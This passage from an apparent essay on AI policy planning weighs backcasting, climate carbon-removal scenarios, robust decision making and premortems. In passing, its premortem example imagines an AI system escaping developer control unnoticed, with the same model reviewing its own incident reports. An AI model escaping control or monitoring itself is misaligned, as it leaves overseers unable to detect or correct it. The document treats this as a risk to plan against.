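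Adding detail to a plan does not reliably make predictions more realistic. Wiese and colleagues report that breaking a task into parts helped in some studies but not in others, and that asking for a detailed plan sometimes made predictions worse. Reminders about possible obstacles also had mixed results, perhaps because people who want to finish early find reasons to dismiss them.

*Reference class forecasting*, which starts from how long comparable projects took, has worked better. It has reduced delays and cost overruns in large construction projects. For an AI treaty, the comparable cases are few and varied. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took less than two years to come into force after it opened for signature, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has never come into force. Frightened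 governments might move faster than in any of these cases, but planners who allow one year should explain why they expect that.

### Does planning backward make people more realistic?

Practitioners had long claimed that working backward exposes steps and obstacles that people would otherwise miss. Wiese and colleagues ran what they describe as the first experiments on this. They randomly assigned people to plan a task backward from the end, to plan it forward, or simply to plan it, and then asked how long before the deadline they expected to finish.

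| Task | People | Backward | Forward | No direction given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getting ready for an imagined date | 232 | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Writing an imagined 12-page paper | 136 | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| Their own project, due within a month | 147 | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| Their own project, due within two weeks | 187 | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

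Backward planners expected to finish later in all four experiments. To check whether these later predictions were more accurate, the researchers contacted people in the last experiment again after two weeks. These are the averages, in days before the deadline, for the 125 people who had finished.

| | Backward | Forward | No direction given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted finish | 2.82 | 3.91 | 3.00 |
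| Actual finish | 2.64 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Too optimistic by | 0.18 | 1.93 | 1.21 |

On average, the backward planners were almost exactly right about when they would finish. Wiese and colleagues credit the planners' more cautious predictions, but that explains only part of the result. Compared with people who received no direction, backward planners made nearly the same prediction but finished 0.85 days earlier, so most of their advantage came from finishing sooner. The difference in actual finishing times was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out 36 people who answered the second questionnaire but had not finished, and some of them may have had the longest delays.

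It is not clear why backward planning had this effect. It may lead people to expect more difficulties, but backward planners did so only in the two imagined tasks, with no significant difference in the two real ones. The paper's pooled results suggest a firmer effect on obstacles, but they list virtually identical values for the first and fourth experiments, which looks like a copying error. People who start at the deadline may also just make predictions close to it. The researchers doubt that this fully explains the effect, because their backward planners had worked through all the steps before predicting anything.

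This matters for AI because a backcast usually leaves out any prediction of when the work will be done. The students and adults in the experiments had a fixed deadline and predicted when they would finish. A planner who wants a moratorium by 2032 puts ratification in 2030 because the plan requires it by then, but nobody has predicted that it will happen in 2030. The table of dates is a list of deadlines, though it looks like a forecast.

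A planner can check the deadlines in a backcast timetable by adding a second column. The first column gives the latest date by which each step must happen, and the second gives the date when people who have not seen the first column expect it to happen. If the plan needs a tested inspection method by 2028 and engineers expect one in 2030, the planner has found a two-year gap that the original timetable did not show.

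### Motivation and confidence

Working backward may also make people try harder. Jooyoung Park, Fang-Chi Lu and William Hedgcock tested this in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* (2017). In one experiment, 53 American undergraduates arranged 15 study activities for a real exam, either from the exam backward or from the first day forward (Iasevoli, *Teach Students to Plan in Reverse, Study Suggests*, 2018). In another, 60 students at a Chinese business school did the same for an imagined job interview. In both, the backward planners said they would put in more effort.

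A further experiment looked at results, not just at what people said. Park writes in Quartz (*The order in which you plan makes a difference*) that students who planned backward for a final exam got better marks than those who planned forward. Ünlü (2024) reports in *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning* that the two groups had wanted similar grades, so ambition does not seem to explain the difference.

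The benefit of planning backward depended on how complicated the plan was. When students planned for a final exam, those who worked backward had a clearer idea of the steps, felt less time pressure and were more confident of success. For a simpler midterm exam, the direction of planning made no difference to motivation, and those who worked backward felt more time pressure.

Later work is less encouraging. Ünlü had 104 people put 19 tasks in order for an imagined company event that was either one month or six months away. Planning backward made people more confident that the event would succeed, particularly when it was six months away, but it did not make the plan clearer, and planning forward felt easier. Boulton (2019), in *Started from the future now we're here*, tried something closer to a backcast by asking students to describe their ideal future selves and plan how to get there. Across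 three studies, Boulton found some evidence that planning backward raised motivation for short-term visions, but none that it did for long-term ones. Because the results were inconsistent, Boulton advised companies to be careful about promoting such exercises.

The extra confidence from backcasting can help or mislead. Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?* suggests that people who plan backward from a goal assume they reached it, while people who plan forward from the present have to consider what might stop them. That assumption may be harmless or even useful for a student, whose mark depends largely on her own effort. But a treaty depends on what other governments do, and an American planner's confidence does not change what China decides.

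An AI workshop could therefore find more of the necessary steps and still leave its participants too hopeful. The organisers can check by asking everyone to estimate the chance of success before and after the day. If the average rises from 10% to 25%, they should ask whether participants learned something that could justify the increase, such as a new route to success, or only spent six hours imagining it.

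All these experiments tested individuals, mostly on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. Wiese and colleagues note that nobody knew whether the effect would hold in groups that plan together, which is how most policy backcasts work.

### Carbon removal and the assumed technology

Climate policy has the best-documented example of a plan that came to rely on something nobody had built at scale. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments aimed to keep global warming well below 2°C. Researchers looked for ways to do this using *integrated assessment models*, computer models that combine the economy, energy, land use and the climate. Such a model can search for the cheapest way to stay under a given temperature limit. This is much like backcasting, because the end state is chosen first and the model then finds a path to it.

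Anderson and Peters (2016) examined 76 of the resulting scenarios, all with at least a 66% chance of staying below 2°C. In these scenarios, the world could emit roughly 600 to 1,200 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide before temperatures peaked. At the emissions rate of the time, about 40 billion tonnes a year, that would take only 15 to 30 years.

The scenarios closed the gap with *negative emissions*, the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. In many of them, the amount removed was about as large as the whole remaining allowance. Most relied on growing plants, burning them for energy, and storing the carbon dioxide underground. The crops would typically cover one to two times the area of India. Some scenarios had the technology spreading widely as early as 2030, though in 2016 there was one large demonstration plant.

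*Ethics of negative emissions* reports that about 87% of the 2°C scenarios assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and all of the 1.5°C scenarios, used negative emissions.

Anderson and Peters explain that the models often assumed perfect knowledge of future technology and gave less weight to costs that fell later. Suppose that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide in 50 years will cost $300, while avoiding a tonne today costs $40. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the future $300 counts as only about $26, so the model puts off the work. If it also treats the technology as certain to arrive, it sees no reason to insure against failure. (The prices and the discount rate are invented.)

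The assumption of carbon removal was easy to miss because modellers generally reported net emissions. Readers saw one line falling towards zero and could not tell how much fossil fuel people were still burning. Anderson and Peters found that policymakers, and even many academics, did not realise how much removal the scenarios contained.

Anderson and Peters called reliance on future carbon removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". If governments cut emissions slowly because they expect removal later, and removal then fails, it will be too late to make the missing cuts. Poor communities that have emitted very little would suffer most. Anderson and Peters wanted governments to fund research on the technology while cutting emissions as if it would never work at scale.

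*The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) examines how the scenarios affected politics. It argues that pathways have a "world-making" power, meaning they can help create the future they describe. A technology that appears in nearly every official pathway to a target starts to look like an available option, regardless of what engineers think of it.

Lackner and colleagues, who support carbon removal, replied to Anderson and Peters in a letter that Geoengineering Monitor reprinted in *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016). They wrote that Anderson and Peters had no evidence that faith in removal was delaying emission cuts. They argued that countries were cutting too little because each hoped to benefit from others' cuts, and that giving up on removal would not change that. They compared removal to a life preserver, which is worth throwing to a drowning man even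 if it may not save him.

Anderson and Peters answered that relying on removal was more like knowingly letting someone jump into a torrent and telling him that an undeveloped technology might save him. They also pointed out that 2°C scenarios without removal involve considerably less fossil fuel use. That is true, but it shows only that the assumption permits slower cuts within the models, not that any government cut less because of it, which was Lackner's point. Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield (2018), in *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by negative emissions technologies*, say it is difficult to determine whether the prospect of removal is significantly delaying cuts.

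Some of the modellers replied in *Open discussion of negative emissions is urgently needed* (van Vuuren, Hof and colleagues, 2017). They agreed that nearly all 2°C scenarios used removal, that investment in it was small, and that people had reasons to worry about using it on a large scale. But they warned that unless governments made explicit decisions soon, its use would "simply be forced on us" by the Paris targets. On this view, the scenarios showed the consequences of delay. Ottmar Edenhofer of the IPCC said in answers published by Skeptical Science that meeting the Paris aims depended very much on which removal options turned out to be available.

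The modellers are right that a scenario can show what a target requires without promising that anyone can do it. But the same model run can be read as "this target requires carbon removal on a huge scale" or as "we can meet this target", and politicians have an obvious reason to prefer the second reading.

### The same mistake in an AI plan

Some AI plans have companies keep building more capable systems now and rely on those systems to work out how to make their successors safe. Much like the carbon scenarios, these plans allow more danger today because a future technology is supposed to deal with it.

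Suppose a company can either slow down and use existing safety methods, with a 4% risk of catastrophe, or carry on in the hope that a future alignment method arrives in time. The risk of carrying on is 1% if the method arrives and 30% if it doesn't. A planner who assumes that it will arrive compares 1% with 4% and carries on. But if the method has a 70% chance of arriving, the risk of carrying on is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 30%, or 9.7%. With these invented figures, carrying on is safer only if that chance is at least about 90%.

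Not every missing technology is this dangerous to assume. It depends on what people do while they wait.

| Technology that the plan assumes | What the plan allows in the meantime | What happens if it never arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices for inspecting data centres | Research and negotiation | Governments have no treaty they can verify, and the research money is mostly lost |
| Alignment methods invented by future AI systems | Companies build more capable systems | The world has very capable systems that nobody can trust |
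| Switches that let rivals disable each other's data centres | Countries accumulate chips under a treaty | If the treaty collapses, the race resumes with far more computing power |

The case in the first row can still do harm if governments delay other precautions because they expect a treaty. But it mostly wastes money and time, whereas the other two cases leave the world worse off than if nobody had relied on the technology.

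A planner can look for this problem by removing the assumed technology and reworking the plan. If the end state is now out of reach, she should say so on the plan's first page, just as climate modellers should report carbon removal separately from emissions. She should also compare what exists with what the plan needs, because a device that has worked once in a laboratory is far from one that works in every large data centre while the centre's owner tries to cheat.

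Under Anderson and Peters's advice, governments would fund the missing technology but make plans that are safe without it. That is sensible where a safe alternative exists, but a treaty that needs verification has no safe version without it, so its planner needs a decision date instead. For example, if nobody has demonstrated an inspection method by the end of 2028, the government would switch to a plan that does not need one. The AI 2040 team moved towards this approach by adding a crash programme for verification, which turned an assumption into work that somebody has to fund, though a crash programme can fail too.

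### What backcasting projects changed

Backcasting could still be useful despite all these mistakes if it led people to act, but it takes years to find out whether it did. *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, a book about projects that involved many interest groups, describes itself as the first systematic study of what followed such exercises, seven to ten years after they ended. It looked for *follow-up* and *spin-off*, meaning later activities that grew out of the original project.

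Quist, Thissen and Vergragt (2011), in *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting*, describe the path "from vision to niche". In this field, a niche is a small, protected setting, such as a pilot project, where people can try a new technology or practice before it has to compete with established ones. A workshop can realistically be expected to lead to a niche, but that is much less than transforming a country's energy or food system. For AI, the equivalent would be an inspection trial in one data centre rather than a treaty.

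Even when a pilot succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the backcast caused the success. The organisations that join a backcasting project are probably already interested in its goal, and some would have started a pilot anyway. *Advancing participatory backcasting for climate change adaptation planning* compares the settings, methods, results and impact of ten projects in Africa, Europe and North America. Such a comparison can suggest which designs work better, but it cannot show what would have happened if the same people had spent the same time on exploratory scenarios or an ordinary planning meeting.

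There is little controlled evidence on backcasting in policy. The randomised experiments involved students and other individuals planning for exams, dates and household projects, and the studies of real policy projects had no control groups. None of this work shows that governments choose better AI policies when they backcast.

Organisers of AI backcasts could at least make later evaluation possible by recording, before the workshop, what each participant's organisation already intends to do. A few years later, an evaluator could then tell which projects were already planned before the workshop. The Hungarian experts who met in 2022 set their first steps for 2025, so someone could already check how many of those steps happened and ask the people responsible whether the workshop influenced them.

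## Using both methods to set and check priorities

Planners can reduce the errors of both methods by working backward from the same goal in several exploratory scenarios. If one route to the goal depends on friendly governments, they have to find another route for scenarios without such governments.

### A working order

Suppose a planner has a goal for 2032: if a developer loses control of a dangerous AI system, somebody outside the company knows within a day. She could proceed like this:

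1. Build three to five exploratory scenarios that leave out her own new policies, or borrow a set such as the British one of 2026.
2. Backcast from the goal inside each scenario. In Transformation Economy, two American companies have the leading systems, so she could station inspectors at both. Open Frontier has too many developers for that, and she would need reports from the companies that rent out computing power. In Take-Off, whatever she chooses has to be working before 2029.
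3. Keep the actions that recur. All three of these routes need a legal duty to report incidents and a team that can investigate them.
4. Mark the actions that pay off in only one future, such as the inspectors, and note what each would cost and how long it would take to set up.
5. Choose signs that would show which future is arriving, and decide in advance what to do when they appear.

The goal has to stay the same in every scenario. Otherwise each group will gradually adopt a goal that its own scenario makes easy to reach, and the actions that recur will no longer serve a common purpose.

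An action that helps in only one future may still deserve funding now if it takes two years to set up, because signs of that future may come too late to start then. If setup takes only two months, the planner can wait for a sign.

### Four futures for European water

The best-documented trial of this procedure comes from SCENES, a project on Europe's fresh water that the European Commission funded from 2006 to 2011. *Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development* (Kok, van Vliet and colleagues, 2011) describes the project's work at the European level. Stakeholders and project experts wrote four scenarios for 2050: Economy First, in which markets dominate; Policy Rules, in which European Union policy leads; Fortress Europe, in which Europe closes its borders; and Sustainability Eventually, in which local, greener communities gradually take over.

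At a January 2010 workshop in Paris, four groups each took one scenario as fixed and worked backward from a sustainable water supply. They produced 243 obstacles, opportunities, milestones and actions. Comparing the four backcasts then yielded 15 robust elements, including public awareness campaigns, water pricing and other economic instruments, and investment in technology.

That count is generous. The project looked for robust elements in three ways, and only awareness-raising turned up in all three. Some of the 15 are not actions, such as lack of money and weak governance. These are still useful, because a plan that runs short of money in all four futures needs a better source of funding whichever one occurs. Technology appeared in every backcast, but the groups had very different technologies in mind. Kok and colleagues concede that none of the elements seems fully robust, because the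 timing, the responsible body or the source of money differed between scenarios.

The goal also shifted, because each group accepted sustainable water only as far as another priority allowed, such as economic interests in Economy First and people's security in Fortress Europe. Of the 13 stakeholders who filled in a questionnaire, 85% were satisfied with the exploratory scenarios but only 54% with the robust strategies, which some found too general.

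The project repeated the exercise in ten smaller areas, including the Baltic region, Crimea and the Guadiana basin in Spain. Van Vliet and Kok (2013) report in *Combining backcasting and exploratory scenarios to develop robust water strategies* that these workshops produced about 500 actions, which the organisers summarised as 130 strategies. They counted 59 robust strategies, between two and 12 in each area that looked for them. The most common were financial measures such as taxes and subsidies, which six areas chose, followed by integrated legislation and awareness-raising, with five areas each. No strategy was robust in all ten areas, partly because some areas were short of water and others had too much pollution.

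The scenarios influenced the backcasts. Participants found an average of 11.7 obstacles per backcast in Fortress Europe and 6.8 in Policy Rules, and they proposed different remedies. At Lake Peipsi, on Estonia's border with Russia, they found no way to reduce phosphorus to their target level. That result is useful because planners then know to change the goal or look for new methods.

However, "robust" was a weaker standard in some areas than in others. Only three of the ten areas used all four scenarios, and an action passes more easily when it has to work in two futures than in four. Two areas backcast only within the Sustainability Eventually scenario, because time was short and participants considered it the only desirable future. Only one of them later checked its strategies against the other three scenarios.

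Van Vliet and Kok conclude that neither method alone could have produced their list. But they had no comparison group, and an ordinary meeting of water managers would probably have suggested education and monitoring too. Of the participants, 88% rated the workshops at least 4 out of 5, but only 69% thought the backcasts were usable for managing a river basin. There is no evidence yet on whether the rivers benefited.

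Time was a problem throughout, because the participants had to write the scenarios before they could use them. A shorter version may be possible. *Exploring the potential of combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenarios* describes a one-day exercise in the Netherlands with people from the forest sector.

### Choosing between three programmes

The planner then has to choose between the actions on her list. Suppose a ministry can fund one of three programmes: research on verifying AI agreements, a team that responds to AI incidents, or help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The payoffs in this table are invented.

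| Programme | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Average | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification research | 1 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Incident response | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.3 | 5 |
| Help for displaced workers | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4.7 | 8 |

*Regret* is how far a choice falls short of the best choice in the same future. In take-off, for example, the best programme scores 10 and incident response scores 5, so a ministry that chose incident response has a regret of 5. Across the three futures, the regrets are 4, 4 and 0 for verification, 0, 2 and 5 for incident response, and 1, 0 and 8 for help for workers.

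A ministry that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should choose verification. If it instead weights the three futures equally and compares averages, it should choose incident response. Incident response is also the natural robust action because it ranks first or second in every future.

The two rules give different results because averaging counts all of verification's losses in the two slower futures, while the regret rule counts only the largest shortfall, which for incident response is the 5 points it loses in take-off. Neither rule uses any evidence about which future will occur.

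Both rules also depend on choices that should not matter. If the planner splits take-off into two scenarios with the same payoffs, equal weighting gives take-off half the total weight, and verification has the highest average, 6.25 against 5.25 for incident response. The result of the regret rule depends on which other programmes are compared. If a fourth programme is added with a payoff of 9 in slow progress and 0 otherwise, nobody would choose it under either rule, but it raises the regret of verification in slow progress to 8. Incident response then becomes the choice under the regret rule.

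The disagreement is therefore a reason to find out which facts would settle the matter, such as the chance of take-off, rather than argue about rules. If the other two futures are equally likely, help for workers has the highest expected payoff when the chance of take-off is below about 14%. Incident response is best between 14% and 37.5%, and verification is best above that. If the planner has ruled out slow progress, help for workers is best when the chance of take-off is below a third, and verification is best when it is higher. Incident response is never the best choice in that case, and it looked safe largely because it does well when progress is slow.

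The other fact is the payoff from verification in the take-off scenario. The two rules give different answers only if that payoff is between 9 and 11. Below 9, both lead to incident response, and above 11, both lead to verification. Since nobody could estimate such a payoff to within a point, the ministry should treat the two programmes as roughly tied and choose between them on other grounds, such as which one it could start later.

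It could also split the budget equally between verification and incident response. If half the funding produces half the benefit, the split yields benefits of 3, 5 and 7.5 in the three futures. The largest regret is then 3, lower than for any single programme, and the average benefit is almost as high as for incident response alone. But a half-funded inspection device may provide much less than half the benefit of a fully funded one.

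### Robust decision making

*Robust decision making* extends this kind of checking to thousands of futures. Robert Lempert and others at the RAND Corporation developed it for problems where people can't agree on the probabilities. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) says the aim is better decisions rather than better predictions.

Robust decision making starts with a proposed plan, whereas a conventional analysis first decides how likely each future is and then ranks the options. Analysts and officials list their goals, the possible actions, and the uncertainties, and build a computer model that connects them. The model calculates how the plan performs in many futures. A statistical program then searches the results for the sets of conditions that best distinguish futures where the plan succeeds from those where it fails, and each set becomes a scenario.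 The officials revise the plan to cope with those conditions, often by adding a step to take only if a warning sign appears, and test it again.

In an early application, Lempert and David Robalino studied how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by comparing a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both together, and neither. Their model simulated businesses choosing energy technologies and had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly businesses learned from one another. They kept 1,611 versions of the model that matched the history of 1950 to 2000. By mid-century, emissions in these versions differed by up to a factor of ten.

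The tax alone did best if clean technology spread easily and climate damage was low, but even then the combination did only slightly worse. In most other conditions the combination did much better. Lempert and Robalino then had a computer search the inputs they had not examined for a future that would overturn their conclusion. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

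A reader of that study can judge for herself whether the conditions that favour the tax alone are likely enough to justify choosing it, without having to accept anyone's forecast.

There are more examples of this approach being used than there is evidence that it leads to better decisions. Water planners have applied it to the Colorado River, and its developers say it helped rival users agree on what threatened them. It has had a few laboratory and field evaluations, and its developers want many more. *A history of futures* (2012), a broader review, covered six decades of scenarios in Dutch water policy. It found that the change from predicting futures to exploring them had made robust decisions more feasible, but that planners were not yet making full use of scenarios for this purpose.

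The computer version is hard to apply to AI. Lempert and Robalino could check their model against 50 years of data on energy and growth, but nobody has comparable data on AI treaties or AI takeovers, so a thousand runs of a model would mostly reflect its author's guesses. A planner can still follow the same order by hand, starting from her plan and writing down the conditions that would make it fail. The reporting duty in the earlier example would fail if the developer had not noticed the escape, or if the system were an open-weight model running on a stranger's computers. This method complements scenario scrutiny, in which the writer looks for a plausible story where the plan succeeds.

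### Choosing signs

RAND had earlier developed a simpler method, *assumption-based planning*, to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners list the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were wrong, and pick out those that could fail during the plan's lifetime. For each of these, they look for a way to make the assumption less likely to fail, a fallback in case it does, and a *signpost*, an event or trend that would show it failing.

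A good sign is common in one future and rare in the others. Suppose the ministry gives take-off a 20% chance and considers the other two futures equally likely, so it has chosen incident response. It watches for AI systems doing most of the research at a leading company. If that has an 80% chance of happening by a certain date in take-off and a 20% chance in each of the other futures, seeing it raises the chance of take-off to 50%. That is above the 37.5% threshold, so the ministry should switch to verification. If the sign had a 60% chance of appearing in the other futures, seeing it would raise the chance of take-off only to 25%, and the ministry should carry on as before. (These figures are invented too.)

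The sign also has to appear early enough for the ministry to act on it. If it might come too late, the ministry could fund the slowest part of the verification work now, perhaps a small engineering team and a test site, and hold the larger spending until the sign appears.

### The premortem

In a *premortem*, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique in 2007. The leader describes the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone privately writes down reasons for the failure, including any they would keep to themselves out of politeness. They take turns reading out one reason each until the lists are finished, and the leader uses the results to strengthen the plan.

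Klein's example is a military project to build software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, someone who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers had a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention.

For the reporting duty, the leader might say, "It is 2032. A company lost control of an AI system in March, and nobody outside the company knew until May." One official writes that the company had logged it as an ordinary software fault. Another writes that the law covered only released models, and this one was still in testing. A third writes that the investigators had been using the same model to read the incident reports.

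The premortem is a useful partner for backcasting, which can leave people too confident. Several experiments suggest that it lowers confidence:

- *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students judged a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. Their confidence also recovered the most once they had proposed solutions.
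- Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked 53 students to judge a plan for responding to a security breach. Imagining failure lowered confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly, so an organiser who can't get everyone into a room could probably collect reasons by email.

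Lower confidence helps only if people were too confident before, and finding real problems matters more. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" by 30%. *The premortem* points out that the 1989 experiment he cited counted the reasons without judging their quality.

In a 2016 study that did judge quality, Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. Experts then scored the answers without knowing which method each team had used. Teams that did a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at spotting the disasters that the real project's planners had missed. There is also a little evidence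 on performance. When 52 army cadets worked in teams on timed field exercises, they committed fewer fouls after a premortem than after a standard military review of their plan, and planning took no longer.

The main warning comes from *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), which reports four studies with 2,345 participants. People predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence, but it also led people to blame their imagined failures on factors outside their control, such as luck or the weather. It did not affect whether they acted to improve their results.

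Officials who run a premortem on an AI treaty could easily list causes such as Chinese cheating and American elections and leave out their own mistakes. The leader could ask each person for at least two reasons the treaty might fail that start with their own organisation, then assign every serious reason an owner and a deadline. Nobody has tested whether this fixes the problem, but it takes little effort.

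### Bland actions and false comfort

Robust actions are often dull. The water planners recommended education, monitoring and better legislation, and the British AI scenarios led to similar advice about teaching people to use AI safely. This is partly because an action described in general terms can mean something different in each future, so vague actions pass the comparison where specific ones fail. When Van Vliet and Kok looked for what strategies from different areas had in common, they found that the items became vaguer as the lists got shorter.

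One remedy is to test actions only after someone has stated who will do what, by when and with whose money. "Improve incident response" will pass in any scenario, so the planner learns nothing from testing it. A more specific action, such as "The interior ministry hires 30 investigators by June 2028 and can demand records from any company that trains large models", might fail in Open Frontier, where many of the relevant companies are abroad. Some of the more practical results in the water project, such as a cross-border water commission for the Baltic, came from single areas.

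Blandness is also less of a problem if the planner keeps the actions that matter in only one future. A portfolio can combine a few bland measures, cheap early work on some specialised ones, and money held in reserve. In the workshops that Phadnis and colleagues ran, seeing several scenarios led experts towards flexible options of this kind. But some problems have no robust answer. A government cannot partly join a moratorium, for example, and searching for an action that suits everybody may only postpone the decision.

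A poor set of scenarios is more dangerous, because it can make a fragile plan look robust. Van Vliet and Kok describe a Swedish team, Svenfelt and colleagues, who collected proposed environmental actions by questionnaire and tested them against four scenarios. The vast majority worked only in the two scenarios with heavy government regulation. With only those two scenarios, the team would have called nearly all of the actions robust.

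Someone planning for AI safety could make the same mistake by using five scenarios that all assume companies obey the law, or that officials can still tell what AI systems are doing. Adding scenarios doesn't help if they share the same assumption. Even Lempert and Robalino's 1,611 futures came from one model, so their search for counterexamples could find only futures that the model could produce.

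This objection has no complete answer, because nobody can check a plan against a future that nobody has thought of. But the planner can ask outsiders to write a scenario meant to defeat the plan, and she can report results as "worked in four of the five futures we tried", with the shared assumptions listed underneath. When an action recurs, she should also check whether it worked when tested in each scenario or was only proposed repeatedly because the same people sat in every group.

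### Questions for judging a published AI scenario

Someone who reads an AI scenario written by others can use the same ideas to decide how far it should change their priorities.

A scenario's format is a poor guide to its kind, since *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* are different kinds but both are dated stories. If the authors don't say which kind they wrote, readers can ask what would prove the scenario wrong. A forecast is wrong if events turn out differently, and a normative scenario is wrong if its route is unworkable or its destination is bad. Neither test applies to a single exploratory scenario, so readers need to see the rest of the set.

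**What does the scenario hold fixed?** The British scenarios leave out new British policy, and *AI 2040* has the United States make only good decisions. Authors usually state assumptions like these. To find the unstated ones, it helps to look for things that never change in the story, such as which companies lead, whether the courts function, or whether chips keep getting cheaper.

**Which risks can the scenario not show?** A scenario without a treaty can't show anyone cheating on one, and a scenario that stops in 2030 can't show a ten-year pause lasting too long. If every character runs a company or a country, harm to office workers may never come up.

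A reader can find the steps a plan depends on by removing them one at a time and seeing whether the ending still follows. Those steps deserve the closest checking. In an exploratory scenario, the step to look for is the event that causes the harm. The two endings of the Centre for Future Generations' *Plateau* depend on whether one enormous training run succeeds, so a reader who thinks the run is unlikely to happen has little reason to plan around either ending.

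Each method can be used to check priorities set by the other. For the top recommendation of a normative scenario, readers can ask whether it would still help in several futures where nobody attempts the plan. For a recommendation from an exploratory scenario, they can choose a good outcome, work backward, and see whether the recommendation is needed along the way. In *AI 2040*, devices for inspecting data centres do badly on the first test because they are of little use without an agreement. Letting outsiders see how companies develop and use their best models does better. It would have helped in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's choices were mostly hidden, and an agreement like the one in *AI 2040* also needs it. Inspection devices may still be the better investment if an agreement is likely enough.
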